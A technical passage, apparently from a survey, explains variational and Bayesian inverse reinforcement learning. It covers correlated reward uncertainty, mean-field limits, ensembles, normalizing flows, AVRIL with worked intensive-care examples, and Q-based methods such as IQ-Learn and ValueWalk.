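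Correlations can also make a total more certain. The terms that potential-based shaping adds to the rewards cancel along a path, except at the two ends. Suppose we know the reward except for shaping, the potential Φ is independent across states with variance 1, and γ = 0.9. The discounted total along a deterministic path of ten transitions between distinct states then has a standard deviation of 1.06. If we kept each reward's variance but ignored the correlations, we would get 2.9. Bajgar and colleagues consider correlations essential for related reasons: adding the same constant to all of a state's action values leaves the likelihood unchanged, and the Bellman equation links the values along a path.

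### Rewards that are themselves random

All of this assumes that the reward is a fixed but unknown function. If a plan visits the same state ten times, it collects the same unknown reward each time. If that reward has a variance of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 10. If the reward were drawn independently at each visit, the standard deviation would be about 3.2.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) studies rewards that fluctuate. Its motivating examples include robots handling fragile objects, where contact is unpredictable, and dopamine signals in animals, which vary a lot from trial to trial. If a state gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the reward has a standard deviation of 5 however much data we collect, but an informative enough data set can remove our uncertainty about its average. Randomness in the reward itself is called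 aleatoric uncertainty, and lack of knowledge about it is called epistemic uncertainty.

A Boltzmann-rational expert responds only to expected rewards, so under that model the demonstrations contain no information about fluctuations in reward. Instead of using that model, Wu and colleagues compare the whole distribution of the expert's total reward with that of the learned policy. They look for rewards under which the expert is at least as likely as the learned policy to exceed any given total, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

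The two approaches are easy to confuse because their formulas look similar. Wu and colleagues turn violations of their condition into a likelihood, add a prior, and fit a distribution q(r | s,a) by maximising an ELBO. They also call the target a posterior. But in their model a wide q describes a reward that varies from one visit to the next, while in AVRIL it describes a reward the learner does not know. Wu and colleagues draw this contrast too, describing Bayesian IRL as uncertainty about the parameters of a deterministic reward. Reward models for language have the same ambiguity. Some output a mean and a variance for each answer, and *RewardUQ* classifies that variance as aleatoric. More variance may then mean people disagree about the answer, and more comparisons will not reduce it.

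### Correlating the rewards through a kernel

The most direct repair for independent Gaussians is to add the missing correlations. Besides a mean and a standard deviation σ, the network can output a short list of numbers e(s,a), called an embedding. A kernel k then sets the covariance between two rewards to

σ(s,a) σ(s',a') k( e(s,a), e(s',a') ).

Training can move two embeddings closer together when uncertainty about their rewards should be correlated, so the network learns these correlations as well as the mean. Bajgar and colleagues apply this design to action values, then derive the rewards from those values.

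As with other Gaussian processes, the computation grows with the cube of the number of state–action pairs considered together, which is manageable for a batch of 64 but not for a million. The common squared-exponential kernel is always positive, so a Gaussian process that uses it directly on rewards cannot represent the negative correlations that shaping produces along a path. Placing the kernel on action values avoids this problem, because shaping shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount.

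### Distributions over network weights

Another way to get correlated rewards is to make the network's weights uncertain. Each sample of the weights then defines a complete reward function. Even if the weights are independent of each other, the rewards are correlated, because each weight affects the reward in many states. A mean-field distribution over weights can therefore represent correlations between rewards, which a mean-field distribution over rewards cannot, but it has a characteristic failure of its own.

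If demonstrations show driving at 30 km/h in town and 110 km/h on a motorway, with nothing in between, a sensible posterior would be less certain about the reward at 70 than at either of those speeds. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that some mean-field networks cannot fully express this. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If the speeds are rescaled so that 30 becomes −1 and 110 becomes 1, then 70 becomes 0. If the reward has a variance of 0.01 at each end, its variance at 70 can be at most the sum, 0.02.

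The main step of the proof is short. Hold the first layer fixed. The output is then Σ wᵢhᵢ(x) + b, where hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, and if the wᵢ are independent, its variance is

Σ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)² + Var(b).

Each hᵢ(x)² is convex, because it is zero on one side of a threshold and a rising parabola on the other. A sum of convex curves is also convex, so it cannot bulge upwards between two low points. Correlated weights would add terms in hᵢ(x)hⱼ(x), which can be negative and so allow a bulge. Randomness in the first layer loosens the bound somewhat, so the limit is the sum of the two variances rather than the larger of them.

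In more than one dimension, the theorem covers only certain line segments, such as those through the origin, and it is restrictive only when the network's uncertainty is low at both ends. But the proof depends only on the family of distributions, so the limitation holds regardless of the training, the prior, or whether the data are measured outputs or an expert's choices.

Foong and colleagues also checked that the approximation causes the overconfidence. On two clusters of points in a plane, they applied a careful sampling method to the same network with 50 hidden units, and the resulting uncertainty rose clearly between the clusters. The mean-field fit was as confident between the clusters as at the data.

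Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance as closely as desired. In their experiments, however, maximising the ELBO did not find such solutions. The fitted standard deviations between the clusters were often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from a distribution that already had the right variance between the clusters, optimising the ELBO removed it, because a worse approximation in the same family had a higher ELBO.

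The 2022 thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* reports a more encouraging result for depth. Its three-layer network, with 100 units per layer, showed substantial uncertainty between clusters, although less than sampling gave. The two results are compatible if depth can help produce this uncertainty but doesn't guarantee it.

The failure is harmful when the uncertainty decides which data to collect. Foong and colleagues tested this on a data set about ship engines, with 14 inputs and 11,934 points. Each method started from five labelled points and selected 50 more, always taking the point where its prediction was least certain. With a Gaussian process that stands in for exact inference, the test error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 under random selection. With a one-layer mean-field network, selecting by uncertainty raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94,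 almost as bad as predicting the average every time. The network kept selecting points at the outside of the data and selected none from whole clusters in the middle. With four layers, selecting by uncertainty was about as good as selecting at random. An IRL system that uses its uncertainty to choose which demonstrations to request from an expert could fail in the same way.

The Laplace approximation keeps the correlations between weights. One trains the network as usual, with a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a Gaussian prior, then approximates the loss near the solution by a quadratic. This gives a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The variance of 0.42 in the two-action example came from the same calculation. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a version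 of this method that also treats the network as linear in its weights near the solution was far better than mean-field inference between clusters of data.

But the matrix has one row and one column per weight, which makes ten billion entries for a network of 100,000 weights, so people simplify it. Keeping only the diagonal brings back the mean-field error, giving 1/2.89 again in the two-action example. Applying the method only to the last layer makes a full matrix practical, since the 64 weights that Brown and colleagues use have only 2,080 distinct variances and covariances, but the posterior then leaves out uncertainty about the features computed by the earlier layers.

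### Ensembles, dropout and subspaces

An ensemble avoids these matrices by training several reward networks from different random starting weights and treating their disagreement as uncertainty. Each member is a coherent reward function, so the ensemble captures correlations between states automatically, and its members can represent quite different explanations of the data. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that different random seeds were enough to produce a diverse set of rewards.

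Ensemble training does not target the posterior, so the spread of the members depends on the initialisation and the optimiser as well as on the data. Ensembles also tend to be small. With five members, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third, even if the members are perfect samples from a normal distribution.

Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt do not identify the overall level of the rewards, so ensemble members can differ by constants that have nothing to do with preferences. *RewardUQ* trains its ensembles with a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which keeps the level near zero. A second penalty preserves some diversity by keeping each member close to its own starting weights.

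Even after that, how one uses the spread matters. *RewardUQ* follows the common practice of giving each answer its own interval and bounding a preference by combining the top of one interval with the bottom of the other. In the two-action example, intervals of two standard deviations would put the probability of choosing action a between 0.12 and 0.98, while the posterior for the difference gives 0.45 to 0.91. The first range is wider because separate intervals ignore the positive correlation between the rewards and assume the worst combination.

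Dropout takes even less computation, since it needs only one network. It switches off random units during both training and prediction, and repeated predictions give a spread. Foong and colleagues proved that with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, the variance is convex, so between two points it can never exceed the larger of the variances at those points. They also cite an older objection by Osband and colleagues that duplicating the whole data set does not change the distribution if the dropout rate and the penalty on the weights stay the same. The spread would then be the same after 8 choices of a in 10 as after 80 in 100.

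*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares a two-member ensemble with a diagonal last-layer Laplace approximation. The ensemble's uncertainty was a much better guide to how often the robot would succeed, and fitting the Laplace approximation took about five hours for each trained model. The networks in this comparison choose a robot's movements, so the result may not carry over to networks that model rewards.

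Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, did test reward networks. Their own method restricts the weights to

θ = Az + θ*,

where θ* is the result of a short initial training run, z is a list of 200 numbers, and the columns of A are the main directions in which the weights moved during that run. The method keeps a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix over z and updates it after each new comparison with an extended Kalman filter. This standard tool from signal processing treats the preference probability as approximately linear and then applies the exact formulas for Gaussians.

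On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, the method predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than ensembles, dropout, a Laplace approximation and sampling of the last layer. It was about 5 times faster than the ensemble and more than 40 times faster than last-layer sampling, mainly because it processes each comparison once, while the other methods retrain on all earlier comparisons. On the one task where Zhou and Biyik measured calibration, its predicted probabilities were closest to the actual frequencies, though an ensemble had a better Brier score, which also favors decisive predictions.

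Policies trained on the learned rewards, however, performed similarly across all the methods. The policies used the average reward over the samples, so a better distribution could make little difference. The tests also measure only predictions about comparisons, which can be accurate even if the posterior is badly wrong about the rewards' common level.

### Skewed posteriors and posteriors with several peaks

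Apart from ensembles and dropout, the families so far are Gaussian in the rewards, the weights or z. A Gaussian approximates the posterior well in the two-action example. With a Gaussian prior and episodes that end after one action, the posterior always has a single peak, because the log of the Boltzmann probability is a concave function of the rewards. Planning over several steps can produce more than one peak, because Q* involves a maximum over later actions. In Ramachandran and Amir's four-state problem, for example, a high reward at any one of three states explains the behaviour. A single Gaussian centred between these explanations would give its highest density to a moderate reward at all three states, which may be less probable under the true posterior than any of the three explanations.

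A mild extension is to warp the Gaussian by passing each value through an increasing function, which adds skew or heavier tails. The correlations still come from the underlying Gaussian. Bajgar and colleagues suggest this for their method. On a 3 × 3 grid, they found that many of the exact reward posteriors were skewed towards low values, although a Gaussian still roughly matched their means and variances.

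Normalising flows go further. A flow takes a Gaussian sample z and applies a series of invertible transformations, each with parameters to learn. If the result is R = f(z), its density follows from the change-of-variables rule,

log q(R) = log p(z) − log |det J|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The transformations are chosen so that this determinant is easy to compute, which is all the ELBO requires. *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows* (2015) argues that with enough steps such a family is rich enough to contain the true posterior, but leaves a rigorous proof to later work.

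Separate peaks remain hard to fit in practice. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) fitted the same kind of flow to two-dimensional targets with one, two and three peaks. The fit to one peak was statistically indistinguishable from the truth, but the fits to two and three peaks were clearly worse. To leave almost no probability between two peaks, the flow has to stretch a thin slice of the original Gaussian across the whole gap, which requires extreme derivatives. One remedy is to learn the starting distribution too. Variational inference adds another difficulty, because KL(q ‖ p) only mildly penalizes missing a peak entirely, so a flow that can represent three explanations may still fit only one.

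Zhou and Biyik had a related problem with crowd-sourced labels from several people. None of their five methods predicted these labels well, and they suggest that a Gaussian is unsuitable when annotators have different preferences. But a single reward function may then be the wrong model, whatever distribution is used over rewards.

### Comparing a distribution over functions with the prior

The ELBO also contains the divergence from the prior, and a prior for a neural network is hard to choose because nobody has beliefs about individual weights. The standard choice, independent normal weights with variance 1, can be absurd. Foong and colleagues calculate that it gives the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units a prior standard deviation of about 1,000. It would be more natural to put the prior on the rewards themselves, for example with a Gaussian process, and to measure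 the divergence between distributions over functions.

Burt, Ober and colleagues proved in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) that this divergence is infinite for a neural network and a standard Gaussian process prior. A one-weight reward R(x) = wx shows why. Whatever w is, R(2) is exactly twice R(1). A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel gives this exact relation probability zero, so q puts all its probability where the prior has none. A larger network can produce more functions, but it still has a finite number of weights, so the same argument applies with more points. The ELBO is then minus infinity for every setting of the network, so it can't be optimised.

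Independent Gaussians for each state have a simpler version of the problem. If the prior variance is 1 and the fitted variance is 0.5 everywhere, each state adds about 0.097 to the divergence. The total is about 97 for a thousand states and grows without limit as more are added. The balance between fitting the behaviour and staying near the prior therefore depends on how many states the programmer includes.

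A common workaround is to evaluate the divergence at a limited set of inputs, where it can be finite. This always underestimates the full divergence, so the fit can move too far from the prior. Burt and colleagues tested such methods on a linear model with 20 features and 40 observations, whose exact posterior is known. All the methods overfitted to some extent. Drawing a new random set of inputs at each training step worked better than keeping one fixed set.

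Other researchers have changed the measure of closeness. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) replaces the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other and stays finite when the two do not overlap. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) instead regularizes the KL divergence. Both methods lose the ELBO's exact link to the divergence from the true posterior.

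*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the KL divergence and uses the same network for the prior and the approximation. Burt and colleagues had shown that the divergence between functions is then no larger than the divergence between weights, and so is finite. But the prior over rewards is again whatever a network with random weights produces.

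## Fitting a reward network and a policy together

Chan and van der Schaar designed AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning) for settings where the only information is a log of past behaviour. Their main example is intensive care, where the records list each patient's condition and treatment but no reward. The transition probabilities are unknown, and nobody may experiment on patients to see what a different treatment would do. The method therefore has to learn from tuples (s, a, s', a'): a state, the expert's action, the next state and the expert's next action.

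### Why the ELBO is hard to optimise

The reward network has weights φ and returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for each reward. These define the Gaussian q_φ. The prior gives every reward a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a Boltzmann-rational expert, the ELBO is

E_q[ Σ log ( exp(βQ_R(s,a)) / Σ over b of exp(βQ_R(s,b)) ) ] − KL(q_φ ‖ p),

where the first sum runs over the recorded choices and Q_R contains the action values under the reward R. Chan and van der Schaar use the action values of the expert's own policy instead of the optimal ones, so the expert's next action a' takes the place of the maximum in the Bellman equation.

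Improving φ by gradient steps requires the gradient of the likelihood with respect to φ. Sampled rewards are easy to differentiate because each can be written as μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, so its derivatives with respect to μ and σ are 1 and ε. Differentiating Q_R with respect to the rewards means differentiating through the planning problem. When planning involves training a network, this requires going back through every gradient update of that training, and the number of updates has no fixed limit as the environment gets more complex.

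### A second network and a constraint

AVRIL's second network, Q_θ, supplies the action values for the Boltzmann formula in place of Q_R. With this substitution alone, the likelihood would depend only on θ and the KL divergence only on φ, so the best q_φ would be the prior.

Chan and van der Schaar reconnect them through the Bellman equation. Any set of action values implies a reward for each recorded transition,

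δ = Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s',a').

They require this implied reward to be likely under q_φ, meaning that the average of −log q_φ(δ) must stay below a tolerance ε. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers moves the constraint into the objective with a weight λ:

F(φ,θ) = Σ over tuples of [ log ( exp(βQ_θ(s,a)) / Σ over b of exp(βQ_θ(s,b)) ) − KL(q_φ(R(s,a)) ‖ p(R(s,a))) + λ log q_φ(δ) ].

In an exact constrained problem, the tolerance would determine λ. In practice the user sets λ directly.

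Training then takes these steps:

1. Start both networks with random weights.
2. Draw a mini-batch of b tuples from the n in the data.
3. Compute the reward network's mean and variance for each tuple, and the Q-network's action values in s and s'.
4. Add up the three terms and multiply by n/b to estimate the sum over all the data.
5. Compute the gradient by backpropagation and update φ and θ together.
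6. Repeat from step 2 until the objective stops improving.

Training produces a policy, derived from Q_θ, and a distribution over rewards. It involves no planning. It also needs no samples from q_φ, because all three terms have exact formulas. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that this makes training faster than sampling methods by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples those methods need.

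However, F is no longer the ELBO. *X-KD* (2026), which adapts AVRIL to language models, points out that the likelihood term no longer depends on the reward, although the ELBO requires it to, and that the third term links the two only indirectly. Raising F therefore doesn't guarantee that q_φ gets closer to the posterior. The Q-network also has a moving target, since the reward changes while it trains. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) stresses this difference from ordinary reinforcement learning.

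### The three terms for one transition

Suppose a doctor puts a patient on a ventilator, and let β = 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The Q-network gives 1.5 for ventilating, 0.5 for not ventilating, and 1.0 for the doctor's action on the next day. The reward network gives ventilation a mean reward of 0.4 with a variance of 0.5.

The Boltzmann probability of ventilating is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.731, and its log is −0.313. The divergence from the prior is

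½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) = ½(0.16 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.693) = 0.177.

The implied reward is 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.6. The log density of the reward network's Gaussian at 0.6 is −0.612, and multiplying by λ gives −0.306. The total is −0.313 − 0.177 − 0.306 = −0.796.

Raising the value of ventilating from 1.5 to 1.6 would improve the first term by 0.026, because the doctor's choice becomes more probable. It would also raise the implied reward to 0.7, which is further from the reward network's mean and so would worsen the third term by 0.025. The third term pulls the mean reward up towards 0.6, while the prior pulls it down towards 0. The prior's pull is twice as strong here, so the next gradient step lowers the mean.

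### Behavioural cloning with a penalty

With only its first term, AVRIL would be behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. The classifier's raw scores correspond to βQ_θ. Adding the same amount to every action's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores don't measure how good the state is. AVRIL's other two terms remove this freedom to shift the scores. In the ventilator example, adding 1 to both action values on the first day leaves the first term unchanged, but it raises the implied reward to 1.6 and lowers the total by 0.70.

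Chan and van der Schaar's Proposition 1 describes the resulting penalty. Suppose the reward network's mean exactly equals the implied reward. With a standard normal prior, the KL term for one tuple becomes

½( Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s',a') )² + ½(σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The proof only substitutes the implied reward for μ in the formula for the divergence between two Gaussians. The first part penalises the squared implied reward, so AVRIL becomes behavioural cloning with a preference for action values that imply small rewards. An earlier method, RCAL, gives a classifier a hand-added penalty on the implied reward, whereas AVRIL's penalty follows from the prior.

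This squared penalty favours many small rewards over a few large ones, although Chan and van der Schaar call it a sparsity regulariser. A single implied reward of 2 incurs a penalty of 2, while two implied rewards of 1 incur a total penalty of 1. If the expert cares only about one goal state, this prior tends to spread the reward along the path to the goal.

The penalty also determines the shaping potential, which cannot be inferred from the expert's behaviour. Among action values that predict the same choices, the objective selects those with the smallest squared implied rewards at the recorded transitions. A full posterior would instead include every potential, weighted by its prior probability.

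### Rewards for states or for actions

The reward network can score states or state–action pairs, and the choice affects how tightly the constraint restricts the policy. If the reward can depend on the action, any set of action values implies some reward for each pair, and the prior only limits its size. If the reward depends on the state alone, the implied rewards of different actions in that state must roughly agree, so the Q-network must learn where each action leads. For example, with γ = 0.9, an action worth 1.4 that leads to a next value of 1.0 implies a reward of 0.5. Another action from the same state, worth 0.9, implies the same reward only if its next value is about 0.44.

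Chan and van der Schaar argue that a state-only reward makes the policy account for the environment's dynamics, which behavioural cloning can't do. With a state–action reward, some information about the dynamics ends up in the reward instead. They expect this to hurt the policy, but think the reward may then describe the expert's preferences more usefully, for example by giving the reward for ventilating at different blood-oxygen levels.

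### Results on patients and simulators

The medical test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, with one decision per patient per day. In the first task the policy had to predict whether the doctors put the patient on a ventilator. In the second it also had to predict whether they gave antibiotics, which makes four possible actions. The records contain no reward, so Chan and van der Schaar scored each method by how well it predicted the doctors' actions for held-out patients.

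They compared AVRIL with behavioural cloning, RCAL and three other methods that learn from records alone. ValueDICE trains a policy to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. EDM, then the best method for this setting, fits a model of the states together with the policy. DSFN was the only competitor to produce an explicit reward as well as a policy. In the table, AUC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

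| Method | Ventilator: accuracy | AUC | Average precision | Ventilator and antibiotics: accuracy | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.700 | 0.864 | 0.665 |
| ValueDICE | 0.879 | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.710 | 0.863 | 0.675 |
| RCAL | 0.870 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.702 | 0.865 | 0.669 |
| DSFN | 0.869 | 0.905 | 0.885 | 0.683 | 0.856 | 0.670 |
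| EDM | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.682 |
| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.754 | 0.884 | 0.708 |
| Policy retrained on AVRIL's reward | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.927 | 0.718 | 0.864 | 0.665 |

AVRIL had the best score in every column except the AUC for ventilation, where EDM was slightly ahead. AVRIL's advantage was larger with four actions, where its accuracy was almost four percentage points higher than EDM's.

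The other tests were simulated control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Chan and van der Schaar gave each method 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 expert trajectories, keeping only every 20th step, or every 5th in LunarLander. They ran each learned policy for 300 episodes and repeated the whole procedure ten times. AVRIL reached the expert's level in all three problems, but sometimes needed more trajectories than methods built only for imitation. Chan and van der Schaar did not compare AVRIL with earlier Bayesian methods, which they considered too slow.

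### What matching actions reveals about the reward

High accuracy means that Q_θ ranks actions much as the doctors did. It is weak evidence about the reward, since behavioural cloning learns no reward and still comes within two percentage points of AVRIL on ventilation. Bajgar and colleagues give a more extreme example from a 3 × 3 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal. AVRIL's action values stayed close to zero, which was badly wrong in size, but the differences between them were enough to predict actions consistent with the demonstrations.

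The last row of the table reports a more direct test, in which Chan and van der Schaar trained a new Q-network on AVRIL's learned reward, using the same records, and scored the resulting policy. It lost 1.6 percentage points of accuracy on the first task and 3.6 on the second, but was still slightly more accurate than behavioural cloning on both. The reward must therefore contain much of the information needed to reproduce the doctors' decisions.

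However, a reward can pass this test without revealing any goals. Shaping the true reward with the potential Φ(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a) gives each action a new reward of Q*(s,a) − Φ(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Retraining on this reward gives the same optimal policy. But the reward only shows how much worse each action is than the best one, not which outcomes the doctors want. It may also fail in a hospital where treatments have different effects, because the shaping no longer cancels there.

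Retraining from records adds its own error. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that medical records cover only a small part of the possible states and actions, so a learned policy may be optimal only for a biased estimate of the action values. Comparing such a policy with the clinicians can be misleading. In one example, the learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. Some of the accuracy lost in AVRIL's retraining run may come from the retraining itself rather than from the reward.

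Chan and van der Schaar compared a learned reward with the true one on a 10 × 10 grid whose only reward is in one corner. AVRIL gave that corner the highest mean reward, but it also gave 80% as much to a cell two steps away and half as much to another cell on the bottom edge. Both cells have a true reward of zero. The standard deviation was near zero along much of the expert's usual route and high in most places the expert rarely visited. The corner was an exception, with half the maximum standard deviation even though the expert visited it most. The published maps are rescaled, so they show the pattern of the uncertainty but not its size.

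### Adding other kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) keeps AVRIL's two networks and its consistency term, but adds likelihoods for three more kinds of feedback. A person can compare two trajectories, rate one on a scale, or stop the agent when it has done badly for too long. Comparisons and ratings depend on a trajectory's total reward, so the method can sum rewards drawn from q_φ without using action values. Their likelihoods therefore depend on the sampled reward again, as the ELBO requires. The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops still use the Q-network, and Baur and colleagues found that these two kinds of feedback need a non-zero λ.

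They also retrained a policy on each learned reward, this time in a simulator, where the new policy could try out actions. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is one trained on the true reward, the policy trained on a reward learned from 32 demonstrations alone scored 115.7 in LunarLander. When they changed the gravity and wind and trained new policies on the same learned reward, the new policies did better than one that imitated the expert. This is better evidence for AVRIL's kind of reward than matching held-out actions, because the new policies had to work under different dynamics.

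The method could perform well without finding the right reward. For the small grids, Baur and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards. This distance is zero when two rewards differ only in shaping and scale. In a grid with a cliff, a single demonstration gave a respectable return of 80.4, but its EPIC distance of 0.651 was the largest of all eleven combinations of feedback. Using all four kinds of feedback gave a return of 100 and a distance of 0.481, partly because there was more feedback in total. With the total held fixed, one informative kind often did better on the grids than a mixture of several. All the feedback was simulated, so the tests do not include the inconsistencies of real people.

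### A variational method without a reward posterior

The word "variational" in a method's name doesn't guarantee a posterior over rewards. Gui and Doshi (2023), in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a yes-or-no variable O for each step of a trajectory, which records whether the action was optimal. Their method, VLB-IRL, estimates the probability of O in two ways. A classifier estimates it from the state and action by learning to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. The reward network estimates it from

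r + γV(s') − V(s),

where V is the learner's current estimate of a state's value. This quantity measures how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour, and a sigmoid function turns it into a probability.

Gui and Doshi derive a lower bound on the log-probability of the expert's trajectories. Only one term in the bound depends on the reward, the KL divergence between these two estimates of O. Training reduces this divergence, then improves the policy under the new reward, runs it in the environment and updates the classifier with the results. The approximate distribution is therefore over optimality, whereas AVRIL's is over rewards. The bound has no prior over reward functions, and training produces a single reward network. The network can return a random reward value for each step, but the spread of those values is not a posterior over reward functions.

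VLB-IRL does well at its purpose, learning a reward that trains a good policy. In LunarLander its policy scored 268, about the same as the expert's 267. Given noisy demonstrations of a four-legged robot walking, it scored 5,125 to the demonstrator's 4,588. In three simulated tasks where a robot assists a person, it was the only method to achieve the goals, although in bed bathing it scored 11 to the expert's 68. Gui and Doshi say that they have not established how tight the bound is, that the method may not converge to the best solution, and that training can be unstable. VLB-IRL also has to run unfinished policies in the environment, so it can't be used in the hospital setting that AVRIL was built for.

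### One Q-function for many rewards

AVRIL's central approximation is to use one Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this "theoretically suspect", because a Q-function corresponds to one particular reward. They hoped that Q_θ would reflect the expected reward.

The expected reward can be a poor substitute for the full posterior. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable, one placing a prize of 1 behind the left door and the other behind the right. Under either one, an expert with β = 5 picks the correct door more than 99% of the time and earns nearly 1 on average. Under the average reward, each door is worth 0.5, so the expert would choose at random and get 0.5. A single Q-function cannot represent both of the confident experts that the posterior implies.

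The two-action example from the first section gives a numerical check. The expert picks action a 8 times in 10, and each episode ends after one action, so the implied reward equals the action value. The table compares the exact posterior with the maximum of AVRIL's objective at λ = 0.5.

| | Exact, 8 of 10 | AVRIL, 8 of 10 | Exact, 80 of 100 | AVRIL, 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of R(a) − R(b) | 1.16 | 0.44 | about 1.34 | 0.44 |
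| Variance of R(a) − R(b) | 0.45 | 1.17 | 0.06 | 1.17 |
| Variance of R(a) + R(b) | 2.00 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.17 |

The Q-network does reasonably well, predicting action a 73% of the time. The mean rewards differ by much less than the action values because the prior pulls the rewards towards zero. A policy based on the mean rewards would pick action a only 61% of the time.

AVRIL's objective adds one KL term for every tuple, so copying the whole data set ten times multiplies all three of its terms by ten and leaves the maximum where it was. In the ELBO, the likelihood term grows with the data but the KL divergence from the prior counts only once, so evidence gradually outweighs the prior.

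The size of AVRIL's variance depends on λ. If the reward network's mean matches the implied reward exactly, the objective is highest at a variance of 1 − λ, regardless of how often the expert visited the state. When λ is 1 or more, the best variance is zero. Bajgar and colleagues later confirmed by experiment that AVRIL's posterior is very sensitive to λ and often too narrow.

Randomness in the environment also increases the variance. Suppose an action is worth 0.9 and leads with equal probability to one of two states, where the next action is worth 2 or 0. With γ = 0.9, the implied reward is −0.9 for the first state and +0.9 for the second. The third term favors a Gaussian wide enough to cover both values, so at λ = 0.5 the best variance rises from 0.5 to 0.93. This extra variance comes from the random transitions and remains even if the reward is known exactly.

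Bajgar and colleagues add that AVRIL does not represent uncertainty about the action values or the policy. Choosing actions cautiously would require estimating how bad each action could be under the different rewards that fit the data. Most methods for choosing which demonstration to request next also need a distribution over action values or policies, but Q_θ gives only one value for each action.

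## Fitting a distribution over action values and deriving the reward

AVRIL pairs a distribution over rewards with a single Q-function, although every reward in that distribution has a Q-function of its own. QVIRL (Q-based Variational IRL), the method of Bajgar and colleagues, puts the distribution on the optimal action values instead. It then derives the rewards by rearranging the Bellman equation:

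R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[ max over a' of Q*(s',a') ].

Any choice of values for Q* determines exactly one reward function, so QVIRL needs no penalty to keep sampled action values consistent with their rewards. Computing the reward requires no planning, only a maximum, an average and a subtraction for each state–action pair. Two earlier methods also computed rewards this way, IQ-Learn to find a single estimate and ValueWalk to draw samples.

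### A single estimate: IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, wanted to simplify imitation learning. In many earlier methods, one network adjusts the reward so that the expert outscores the current policy, while another adjusts the policy to catch up. This adversarial training is often unstable. IQ-Learn trains only a Q-function. Its policy is the Boltzmann policy with β = 1, and its reward is

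r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')], where V(s) = log Σ over a of exp(Q(s,a)).

V is a "soft" maximum. For action values of 2 and 1 it is 2.31, slightly more than the ordinary maximum, because this model of behaviour adds a bonus for acting randomly. A common version of the method maximises

E_expert[ r − r²/(4α) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)],

where α sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards. The last term is the average reward per step, including the bonus, that the Q-function's own policy would earn. Training therefore looks for a reward under which the expert does well compared with the best available policy.

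The learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards in CartPole, 0.92 in LunarLander and 0.67 in the Atari game Pong. Correlation ignores the scale of the rewards and any constant added to them. Garg and colleagues credit earlier researchers with the idea of inverting the Bellman equation. They warn that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and so do not transfer easily to new environments. IQ-Learn also returns only one reward function, with no measure of how many others would fit.

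### Sampling: ValueWalk

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the shortcut to sampling. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a full set of action values and derives the reward from them, whereas PolicyWalk proposes a reward and then has to plan to find the action values. ValueWalk evaluates the prior at the derived reward and the Boltzmann likelihood at the proposed action values. It multiplies these by a determinant that corrects for the change of variables, since equal volumes of Q-space do not correspond to equal volumes of reward space. In practice, leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to the samples.

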